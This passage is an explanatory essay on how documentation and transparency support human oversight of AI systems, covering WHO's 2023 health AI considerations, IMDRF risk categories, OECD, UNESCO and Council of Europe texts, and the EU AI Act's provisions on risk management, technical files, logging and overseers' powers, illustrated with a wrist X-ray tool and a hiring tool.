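# Transparency and documentation as a precondition for human oversight of AI systems in regulation

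## What documentation, transparency and human oversight mean

Documentation, transparency and human oversight are among the main ways regulators try to control the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Documentation is the written record of how people designed, built, tested and changed an AI system, and what uses they intended for it. Transparency means making information about the system available and understandable to those who must judge or use it. This includes disclosing documents and explaining individual outputs. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, monitor, correct or stop the system, whether they work with it every day or supervise it from outside.

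Documentation and transparency are linked to human oversight by the claim that nobody can oversee an AI system without reliable information about it. This claim underlies the European Union's AI Act and the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health. People could say much the same of drugs or bridges, but machine learning makes the problem harder. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the decision rule, and a reader can at least look for it in the code. In machine learning, the rule emerges from data. The same code can produce a program that finds broken bones or one that sorts tomatoes, depending on the pictures it is trained on. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a reviewer therefore learns very little from the source code of such a system, which contains the learning method but not the resulting rule. Developers often know little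 more. Writing about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, the AI company Anthropic says on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

That leaves an outsider dependent on what the developer wrote down, such as which data went in, which tests it ran and where the system failed. Some of this information cannot be recovered even with access to the finished model. As Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, querying a model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data in training it.

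### Who writes what, and for whom

The provider is the organisation that develops or sells a system, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its work. They pass several kinds of information to each other and to regulators.

| Kind | Author | Main readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Regulators, auditors, assessors | Design, data, tests, risk management, plans for monitoring |
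| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployer and its staff | Purpose, performance, limits, how to oversee the system |
| Model card | Developer of the model | Other developers, buyers, policymakers | Short standard summary of purpose, data, performance and limits |
| Logs | The system, automatically; staff add their overrides | Auditors, supervisors, investigators | What the system put out in each case and what people did about it |
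| Explanation | Software, alongside the output | The person handling the case, or the person it affects | Why the system gave this one output |

Technical documentation is by far the most extensive of these. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) provide templates for it and have each team document what it knows. Data teams record where the data came from and how people labelled it, model teams record training settings and test results, and application teams record intended use and limitations. They also recommend keeping each version unchanged so that others can later reconstruct the system's state at a given date.

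The model card and its counterpart for data, the datasheet, came from research rather than law. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions for the makers of a dataset to answer. It borrows the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- to two-page record for trained models that breaks down performance by groups of people and lists uses for which the model is unsuitable.

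Logs and explanations differ from the rest because they concern individual cases. A loan officer may learn from an explanation that the system marked an applicant down for a short credit history, but not how often it marks down people who would have repaid. A system that is wrong a third of the time can still produce a sensible explanation, so she needs test results or an analysis of the logs to learn its error rate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, asks them in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) to record every override and to audit a fixed sample of decision logs, for example 10%.

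### Two kinds of overseer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as the deliberate activity of one or more people who monitor a system and intervene when its outputs, its processes or the setting create a risk. They distinguish real-time oversight from overseeing the system's behaviour over days or weeks and from enforcing rules and contracts. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient's head scan, a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups.

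The radiologist is an operational overseer, a person who works with a system's outputs and may reject them. Caseworkers and recruiters can fill the same role. The committee is an institutional overseer, as are regulators, courts, auditors and a bank's internal validators. They judge the system as a whole. The two kinds of overseer need different information. A radiologist with a patient waiting has little use for forty pages on data labelling, while a regulator needs more than the highlighted patch on one scan to judge a product.

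Under the definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an overseer must be systematically prepared for the job and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so a person in the loop who merely rubber-stamps outputs does not qualify. The usual cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, since officers would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was nearly always right.

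### Five steps from document to oversight

Imagine a tool that reads wrist X-rays in emergency departments. It gives each image a score from 0 to 100 and flags every image that scores 60 or more, and a doctor then decides on treatment. For the provider's documents to protect a patient, five things have to happen:

1. The provider produces the document, and it is true.
2. Somebody tests its claims.
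3. Limits on use follow from it.
4. The overseer understands it.
5. The overseer can act, and does.

Suppose the provider reports a test on 1,000 wrist X-rays from one hospital. The tool flagged 180 of the 200 that showed a fracture and 80 of the 800 that did not. No patient was under 16. A provider might easily leave out the patients' ages or the 80 false alarms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that model cards cover model details, training data and intended use at length, but are weak on limitations and on how the developer evaluated the model. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ethics guidelines with actual cards and found plenty in the cards about capabilities and reliability but little about fairness or explainability. Large companies do no better on average.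 In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 13 AI developers averaged 40.69 points out of 100, though IBM's score of 95 suggests that the low scores are mostly a matter of choice. These findings don't show whether the disclosed facts are true. Mitchell and colleagues conceded at the outset that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

AI systems therefore need testing, above all external validation, which means testing a system on data and in settings that were not used in its development. Two common measures in such tests are sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system flags (here 180 out of 200, or 90%), and positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right (here 180 out of 260, or 69%).

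Now a walk-in clinic buys the tool. Only 50 in 1,000 of its patients have a fracture. If the tool performs exactly as before, it flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 intact wrists, and the positive predictive value drops to 32%. Two flags in three are now false, although the provider's document was accurate and the software has not changed. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

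positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, and specificity is the share of unaffected patients whom the tool correctly leaves unflagged (90% in this example). The rarer the condition, the less likely a flagged patient is to have it. Sensitivity can also fall if the clinic's X-ray machines or patients differ from the hospital's. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* cites research on model reuse that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent use.

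Once the clinic knows how the tool performs, it has to turn that knowledge into limits. A safe-use threshold is a stated limit on use, and there are three kinds:

- A score threshold is the score above which the system acts, such as the 60 in the example.
- A use condition restricts the patients, settings or purposes for which the system is fit. For the X-ray tool "adults only" would be an obvious one, since the provider tested it on no children.
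- A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards. The wrist tool is too narrow to need one. A developer of general-purpose models might commit itself to extra security once tests show that a model can give real help with building a weapon.

Setting a score threshold means judging which mistakes are worse. Monaghan and colleagues show this with a measure for prostate cancer, the level of a certain protein in the blood divided by the volume of the gland. In a group of 2,162 men, a cut-off of 0.08 caught 98% of the significant cancers but also flagged 84% of the men who had none. A cut-off of 0.15 flagged 43% of those men but caught only 72% of the cancers. Which is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, and statistics alone can't settle that. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted model cards to give the reason for a threshold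 along with the number. Without the reason, the walk-in clinic can't tell whether the provider chose the threshold of 60 to suit a place like it.

Then the doctor has to understand this information, or at least the parts relevant to her patient. She should know that a score of 62 need not mean a 62% chance of a fracture, and that no evidence supports using the score for a ten-year-old. Gaube and colleagues divide this step into three conditions: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. A manual on the clinic's intranet barely meets the first condition and doesn't ensure the other two.

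The last step depends least on documents. The doctor needs the authority to overrule the tool, time to look at the image herself, and the will to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to change a classification, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Even people with the authority to overrule a system may lack the will to do so. The EDPS also describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow the recommendations of a fair system than those of an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's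 interests ahead of fairness.

Each of the later cases tests some of these five steps.

### Necessary, sufficient, useful

People who argue for documentation often conflate three claims: that it is necessary for oversight, that it is sufficient, and that it helps. One good example of oversight without documentation would refute the first, and one failure of oversight despite good documentation would refute the second. Testing the third requires comparing what happened with documentation to what would have happened without it, and evidence for that comparison is much harder to find.

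In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. If they are right, oversight requires some information more or less by definition. But that information need not come from the provider's documents. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender, and found near-perfect results for lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women. At the time, by Mitchell and colleagues' account, the documentation of such models contained very little about performance, if it existed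 at all.

Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that disclosing source code is often unnecessary because cryptography offers other ways to check a decision process. For instance, an agency can publish a sealed digital fingerprint of its rule in advance and later prove that it applied that rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. Both examples weaken the strict claim, but only partly. Buolamwini's discovery came after the products were on the market, which is too late for a regulator who must decide on approval. The cryptographic methods work only if the designers build them in from the start, and they can show that an agency followed its rule consistently but not whether the rule is good. The defensible claim is probably the narrower one that outsiders can measure many error rates themselves but need a record to learn where the data came from, which of the developer's own tests failed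 and what changed between versions.

Few people argue that transparency is enough for human oversight, but a rule that requires only disclosure depends on the assumption that it is. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for oversight count against that assumption, since documents supply knowledge but none of the other three. The EDPS goes further and lists as a flawed assumption the belief that transparency and explanations improve oversight, because a coherent explanation can give users false confidence in a flawed system. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the rules themselves, which may require the wrong information, go unenforced, or fail to change what developers do. California's training data law is an example of the first problem. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, but a person can't learn from such a summary whether the datasets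 include her records.

The most modest claim about documentation, and the easiest to believe, is that it is useful. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) says that disclosure promotes accountability, deters bias by exposing it, lets people challenge mistaken decisions, and gives organisations a reason to understand and validate their own systems. Gebru and colleagues had hoped for something similar from datasheets, and wanted dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. There are fewer measurements of such benefits than arguments for them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. That suggests that developers notice the cards, but download counts can't show whether reading a card led anyone to use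 a model more safely.

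## How the WHO and other international bodies argue for documentation

*Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, published by the World Health Organization (WHO) in October 2023, gives an overview of the questions regulators face when AI enters medicine. It covers six areas, starting with documentation and transparency, followed by risk management, validation, data quality, privacy, and cooperation between regulators and developers. It gives reasons for transparency at length, whereas international texts on AI often endorse it in a paragraph or two. It also connects the developer's records to limits on how hospitals may use the product.

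### Who wrote it, and its legal status

WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information technology, had set up an expert group on AI for health, and one of its working groups wrote the text. The working group's members came from regulators, ministries, universities and industry. They chose the six areas after a literature review in 2020 and assigned each to a subgroup. M. Khair ElZarrad of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, led the subgroup on documentation. The result reads much like the rules for drug trials, which require a company to fix its plan in advance, record every departure from it and let the regulator check.

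WHO's recommendations are binding only where a national regulator turns them into rules. The experts took part as individuals and did not commit their agencies, and they state that the text is not guidance, a regulatory framework or policy. An earlier version, ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022), excludes mandatory provisions from its scope. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, nevertheless called the WHO text "new guidance" in the launch press release, which the World Federation of Neurology (2023) reprinted. All 18 recommendations begin with the word "Consider", so a developer who considers keeping records and decides against it has technically complied.

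### Why a regulator needs the record

The working group says accurate and comprehensive documentation is essential for evaluating health AI transparently. It gives several reasons, some stronger than others.

One is that regulators must be able to retrace how the developer arrived at the product. The group wants a record of the problem the developer set out to solve, the setting in which the system will be used, how the team chose and processed its training data, and why it departed from its plans. With the wrist X-ray tool, somebody had to decide which training images showed a fracture, and it matters whether that was one junior doctor or three radiologists working independently. WHO lists the number, independence and qualifications of these graders among the factors that determine data quality. Without a record of who labelled the images and how, an outsider whose own radiologists disagree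 with the tool may be unable to tell whether bad labels are the cause.

The group also argues that plans fixed in advance guard against data dredging, which means running many analyses and reporting the one that came out well. Suppose a developer tests a worthless tool on 20 separate groups of patients. Under the usual statistical standard, the tool has a 5% chance of passing any single test. The chance that it passes at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that mentions only the successful group would look credible. If the developer had named the group and the measure beforehand, a regulator could compare the plan with the report and see that they differed.

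This works only if the developer can't rewrite the plan afterwards. The group asks for record systems that log access and resist manipulation, and it encourages developers to talk to regulators early. But it doesn't recommend that the developer lodge the plan with anyone else, and a plan kept only on the company's own server is much weaker evidence than one held by a regulator.

For a hospital, the most important reason for documentation is that a system may perform differently in a new setting. Developers usually support an application with results from old patient records, but performance can drop markedly with other patients, machines or working practices, as it did with a widely used sepsis alert. The group writes that without documentation, it is hard to tell whether the results will carry over. The reader needs to know whom the developer tested the system on and where. WHO cites Stanford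 research which found that developers trained most US AI diagnostic tools on patient data from just three states. Nobody could have made that count if developers had not recorded where their patients came from. The group also notes that performance does not always fall. Tools for reading retinal images have done about equally well in different populations, whereas a symptom checker may do worse where the common diseases differ from those in its training data.

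Evaluating an AI product without the provider's documentation is hard but possible, and WHO describes one way to do it. Health authorities and other buyers could keep their own hidden datasets and run each product on them. For example, a ministry with 5,000 labelled X-rays from its own hospitals could measure a tool's sensitivity without opening the provider's file. It would still need the provider's record of the training data, because a fair test requires data that played no part in development, and only that record can confirm that none of the 5,000 images were in the training data. The group adds that testing successive versions on the same images introduces bias, because developers end up tuning the product to the test, even unintentionally.

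Records of changes serve a more practical purpose, since without them a hospital can see that a system's accuracy has dropped but nobody can find out why. Developers typically add training data with each update. If the system suddenly gets worse, investigators have to examine everything that went into the new version, and according to the group the cause is usually the added data rather than any change to the software. The group therefore recommends version control for training data, meaning that the developer keeps each version identifiable and retrievable.

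Good records can also save the developer time. In Japan, a manufacturer that wants to improve an approved device ordinarily gathers evidence, requests the change and waits for another review. The Post-Approval Change Management Protocol lets it submit the plan for the change first. It then collects data as planned and notifies the regulator, which checks that the results match the manufacturer's predictions. The working group seems to have had benefits like this in mind when it wrote that developers should see documentation as an opportunity rather than a burden.

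It also argues repeatedly that documentation builds trust. This is its weakest reason, because trust is desirable only if the system deserves it, and a long document can reassure people who have not read it. The other arguments are better because each describes something a reader can do with the record. However, the group based its arguments on experience with drugs and devices, and did not compare documented tools with undocumented ones to see which harmed fewer patients.

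### From stated purpose to limits on use

WHO treats the intended use as the most important thing a provider documents. This statement covers what the system is for, who should use it, on which patients and in what kind of facility. The level of risk depends on the intended use, and riskier systems need more evidence and record-keeping. An app that encourages healthy eating needs less of both than one that diagnoses disease.

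The working group graded the risk using a table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body in which national regulators work out common approaches. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) had proposed the table for medical software in general. It assigns software to a category from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's output is for the medical decision.

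| What the output does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

The provider of the wrist tool might state that it "flags adult wrist X-rays that may show a fracture, so that a doctor sees those patients first". The output would then drive clinical management, because it affects what happens next without settling the diagnosis. If the regulator regards a broken wrist as a serious condition, the tool falls into category II. If the provider changes the statement to "diagnoses wrist fractures in adults", the same software moves to category III. A version for neck injuries would be in category III if it flagged fractures and category IV if it diagnosed them, because a missed neck fracture can leave a patient paralysed,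 which makes the condition critical.

The category affects what the provider has to prove. In WHO's summary of IMDRF's proposal, a tool in the lowest category needs analytical validation, meaning tests on existing data without a clinical study. If the tool is of a new kind, the provider must also gather performance data from real use and demonstrate a scientific basis. Above category I, regulators also expect clinical evidence, since tests on stored images can't show how doctors will react to the flags or whether the flags disrupt the department's work. WHO regards randomised trials as the gold standard and suggests them for the riskiest tools, particularly those with no record in the setting where they will be used. For other tools, it would accept a study in real use with a suitable comparison group.

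Documentation can also lead directly to restrictions. The WHO suggests that regulators ask whether the developer has considered when the tool should not be used, for instance because the training data included too few patients of a certain kind. If the documentation showed that the provider had not tested the wrist tool on children, a regulator could restrict it to adults.

A regulator might also restrict systems by institution, depending on the risk, approving some for general use and at first allowing others only in what WHO calls "AI-ready" institutions. These would be certified as monitoring the system stringently and having back-up arrangements for when it fails. This is sensible because the regulator can approve a promising product before the evidence is complete, while limiting it to places where staff are most likely to notice mistakes. But results from a few well-equipped hospitals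 are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a rural clinic, so the regulator would need more evidence before lifting the restriction.

The table grades what is at stake but ignores how often the software is wrong. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* accordingly describes the four categories as levels of impact on the patient or on public health. An excellent fracture detector and a terrible one with the same stated purpose fall into the same category, and only later tests can distinguish them. The provider also writes the statement of purpose and has a commercial reason to keep it modest, because "informs the doctor" is easier to prove than "diagnoses", even if busy doctors will treat the output as a diagnosis either way. A regulator who wants to catch this has to look at how hospitals use the product.

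Risk can also change after approval. IMDRF addresses this in a companion document, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). According to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, IMDRF advises readers in the final version to reassess risk as the software changes and warns them not to use its list of considerations as a checklist.

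IMDRF's papers, like WHO's, are not binding, but regulators do adopt them. In September 2025, IMDRF (2025) reported that eight jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and China, had implemented its 2017 document on clinical evaluation of medical software. Five more, including Japan and the United Kingdom, had partly implemented it.

### What WHO concedes

The working group does not claim that documentation will make every system understandable. It notes that when data are limited, simple models such as decision trees often perform as well as complex ones or better, and people can follow how they reach a result. With large and complicated datasets, deep learning may be more accurate but hard to explain. Where a mistake could do serious harm, the group wants the parties to discuss whether the extra accuracy justifies the lack of explanation, and whether additional validation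 can make up for it. Doctors and researchers disagree about whether validation can replace explanation. If WHO is right to allow this, the provider's test records become more important because there is no explanation to rely on as well.

The group reports that there is no universal agreement on what evidence of clinical performance a new AI tool needs before hospitals start using it. So the table shows regulators that category III requires more evidence than category II, but not how much more. The group also admits that the algorithm and the data behind it are often unavailable or poorly documented.

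The group defines transparency more narrowly than the word suggests, as sharing plans, decisions, reasons and data with "the appropriate entities", with due regard for privacy and intellectual property. This definition allows publication but does not require it. The group recommends giving users details of the training data, but much of the documentation might go only to the regulator.

The group's most troubling concession concerns poorer countries, some of which have no regulator for medical devices and rely on decisions made elsewhere. The group points out that AI tools mostly assist specialists in rich countries but may be used without any specialist in poorer ones. An American file on a tool that helps radiologists may be accurate, then, but it describes different conditions from those of a nurse in a clinic with no radiologist. The tool may be less accurate there because the clinic's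 patients have different diseases, and no specialist is present to catch its mistakes. The group recommends local testing and suggests that regulators in rich countries could help developers adapt their products.

That example also exposes a gap in the recommendations. They cover producing documents, testing claims and drawing limits from them at some length, but include little about the person who uses the system. The group thinks transparency can help to educate users and suggests adapting communication to their needs, but none of the 18 recommendations deals with whether a clinician has the time or authority to overrule the system.

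### WHO's work since 2023

WHO has published much more on AI, but nothing that turns the 2023 considerations into a detailed standard. Its *Artificial intelligence* page lists guidance on large multimodal models, dated March 2025. These models handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and they fit poorly into a scheme that starts from a stated purpose. A general chatbot that answers questions about both chest pain and holiday reading has no single medical use for a regulator to place in the table.

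In January 2026 the director-general told WHO's Executive Board that AI applications had outpaced regulators in many places. According to WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), the agency was still developing frameworks for benchmarking, transparency and validation with ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization. It was also preparing a new digital health strategy for 2028 to 2033. *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the countries in WHO's European Region already use AI for diagnosis, while one in 12 has a strategy to govern it.

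WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) bears more directly on the argument for documentation because it deals with the people who are supposed to read the documents. Research ethics committees review plans for studies on human beings before the work begins, so they are a natural place to file a plan that the developer can't later change unnoticed. WHO finds that many AI studies never reach them. National rules may exempt research on anonymised or publicly available data, and private companies may not submit their studies at all. Committees that do receive the plans may lack the expertise to judge them, or may see them before anyone understands the risks. Extending their mandate could overwhelm them, since researchers can now carry out many AI studies quickly. Published research can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months, so a risk that a committee misses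 may soon reach patients.

WHO has also applied similar ideas to health policymaking. In a discussion paper on AI in health policy, summarised in Digital Watch's *WHO outlines opportunities and risks of AI in health policy*, it recommends impact assessments before a ministry adopts a system and human verification of its results afterwards.

### Safety, accountability and the right to contest

WHO's 2023 text is mainly about safety, and its typical reader is a regulator deciding on a product. Other international bodies recommend much the same records for different reasons, which affect who should see the records.

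The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, those who develop and run AI systems should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse a system's outputs and get answers to their questions. The 2024 revision moved this passage, with little change in wording, from the principle on robustness, security and safety to the principle on accountability. The move suggests a shift in the record's use, from helping engineers find faults to helping investigators establish who made a decision and whether it was reasonable. The principle on transparency adds that people harmed by a system should receive information that enables them to challenge its output.

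UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, goes furthest in treating transparency as a precondition. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) describes transparency and explainability as often essential to protecting human rights. It argues that liability law can't work properly without transparency, and that people who can't find out how a system contributed to a decision may lose their chance of a fair trial or an effective remedy. It also accepts limits on transparency, because disclosure can conflict with privacy, safety or security.

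Liability has since become a concern in medicine too. *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, 2026) carries the abstract of a November 2026 WHO policy brief, which warns that the complexity of AI systems can make it difficult for patients to establish fault and causation. It is also often unclear whether the manufacturer, the clinician or the hospital is responsible. Records of versions and overrides would help a court settle these questions, so a company's lawyers may prefer to keep those records short.

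The OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation are voluntary, but the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. States that ratify the Convention must ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and that authorised bodies can obtain it. Where appropriate, the people affected must also receive this information, and it must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced.

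Documentation that satisfies a medical regulator could still fail this test. For example, a hospital's software might put a patient near the bottom of a waiting list. The regulator wants to know how accurately the software ranks patients in general and whom the developer tested it on. The patient needs to know which facts about her determined her place and whether they are correct, because software that is accurate on average could still have used an old test result in her case.

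The treaty gives little detail on what these records should contain. Each state decides which measures provide adequate transparency and oversight in a given context, and whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with the risks they create in some other way. Providers have to look to national or European Union law to find out which tests to report or how long to keep their logs.

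## How the EU AI Act links documentation to human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, settles both of those points for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must keep dated and signed reports of their tests, and organisations that use a system must keep its logs for at least six months. Together with others, these duties bring information from the provider's files to the person who can overrule the system. WHO's working group had little advice for that person, but the Act has one article on what they must be able to do and another that requires their employer to give them the authority to do it.

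Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Many guides to the Act still give the old date.

### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

A system can be high-risk under the Act because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. *EU AI Act Article 26*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, gives CV screening and interview scoring as typical examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I. Under the final text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duties apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products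 from 2 August 2028. The later date would apply to the wrist X-ray tool.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties until their providers significantly change the design. The amendment's recitals also let a provider keep selling copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool with no technical documentation in 2029 if the first copy went on sale before December 2027. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but it gives providers a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged.

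A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the high-risk list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that such providers should no longer have to register these systems in the EU's public database. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement in their deal of 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. The final rule only shortens the form, which must still name the exemption but no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. The provider must write down its full assessment before the system goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see it, but the public will not see the reasons for the exemption. A tool that ranks job applicants doesn't qualify, because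 the Act never allows the exemption for systems that profile people.

### What the provider has to find out and write down

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 and recommends an interview at 70 or above. A recruiter makes the decision.

The provider starts with risk management. Under Article 9, in the amended text published by the European Commission, it must identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and review them throughout the system's life. It must also test the tool before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, the provider might first decide that the tool must recommend at least 75% of the qualified applicants in each group the provider examines, then run it on 2,000 old applications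 that experienced recruiters have sorted into qualified and unqualified.

| Applicants | Number | Recommended by the tool | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, no long career break | 400 | 345 | 86% |
| Qualified, more than a year out of work | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| All qualified | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Unqualified | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |

The tool passes overall but fails for people with a long career break. Since women take such breaks more often than men, the tool could also expose an employer to a sex discrimination claim. The provider can't honestly lower its threshold to 50% once it has seen the results. However, neither the Act nor WHO's recommendations require it to submit the threshold to anyone in advance.

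Article 9 also ranks the remedies. The provider should first remove or reduce the risk through better design, as far as technically feasible. It should then add controls for the remaining risk and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it, so in practice the provider decides and has to defend its decision if an authority asks.

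If retraining doesn't close the gap, the provider can narrow the tool's intended purpose and declare that employers must not use the score to reject people with long career breaks. As the medical examples showed, a provider has a commercial reason to word such statements to suit itself. The Act partly addresses this by defining intended purpose according to sales and promotional materials as well as the instructions and the technical file, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A brochure that promised to "sort every application for you" would count against the restriction in the manual.

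Article 11 requires the provider to record all this in technical documentation before the tool goes on sale, and to keep it up to date. The file must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities what they need to assess that. Annex IV sets out nine headings:

1. a general description of the system, including its purpose and version
2. its design, training data, development and tests
3. its monitoring and control, including its limits and its accuracy for particular groups
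4. why the performance metrics suit the system
5. the risk management system
6. changes over the system's life
7. the technical standards the provider applied, or what it did instead
8. the declaration that the system conforms to the Act
9. the plan for monitoring performance after sale

The fourth heading would matter here because the provider has to justify its choice of metric. The tool is right about 1,750 of the 2,000 applicants, or 87.5%, and a salesperson would probably quote that figure. But three-quarters of the applicants were unqualified, so a tool that recommended nobody would be right 75% of the time. The provider would therefore find it hard to defend the 87.5% on its own.

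Under the second heading, the provider must include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. The Act ties documentation to oversight most directly here, because the provider has to plan the recruiter's role while it can still change the product. If she must read every application from someone with a career break, the tool needs to mark those applications on her screen. But the annex doesn't expressly require the provider to test these measures with real recruiters and count how many of the tool's mistakes they catch.

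The provider may lack information too. Many such tools run on a language model from another company, which has documentation duties under separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs. An employer faces a similar problem if its personnel department starts ranking applicants with an ordinary chatbot. The employer has then turned a general system into a high-risk one, so it becomes the system's provider and has to produce the technical file. The amendment specifies what the chatbot's maker must then give the employer, including adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The maker does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms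 of use could be enough, and the employer would then have to document a system it knows very little about.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks, monitor the system after sale and trace what it did. For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, the article lists minimum contents, including who verified each match. For other systems, it gives only the purposes of logging. A hiring tool might therefore record the time, the score and the software version, but not whether the recruiter opened the application before accepting the score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs do not satisfy the article where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes a minimum record of the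 interaction between person and system. *Record Keeping*, a guide from the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, also recommends logging users' changes. Without such records, a high rate of agreement between recruiters and the tool would be as hard to interpret as the 95% agreement rate that auditors found among Spanish police officers.

### What reaches the employer and the recruiter

An employer that deploys an AI system receives the instructions for use but has no general right to see the technical file. Article 13 requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Transparency therefore depends on what the deployer can do with the information, so a provider can't meet the standard simply by disclosing a great deal.

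The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, its expected accuracy and what might reduce it, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures, planned changes, maintenance, and how to collect and read the logs. Some items are required only "when appropriate" or "where applicable", including performance for particular groups and information that helps explain an output. A provider that wanted to leave the 55% figure out would try to argue that a breakdown by career break was not appropriate. That argument would be weak, because the figure also describes a known risk to fundamental rights, which the instructions must disclose regardless. The information must be complete and concise, and a provider worried about liability will probably favour completeness.

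Article 14 then turns to the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that she is able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- **Understand and monitor the system.** She knows that the tool misses 45% of qualified people with long career breaks, and she can notice when it starts to behave oddly.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** She takes extra care late in a long day, when a score is easiest to accept.
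- **Interpret the output correctly.** She treats a score of 58 as a ranking and not as a probability.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output.** She can invite the applicant with 58 points, or decide not to use the tool for a particular vacancy.
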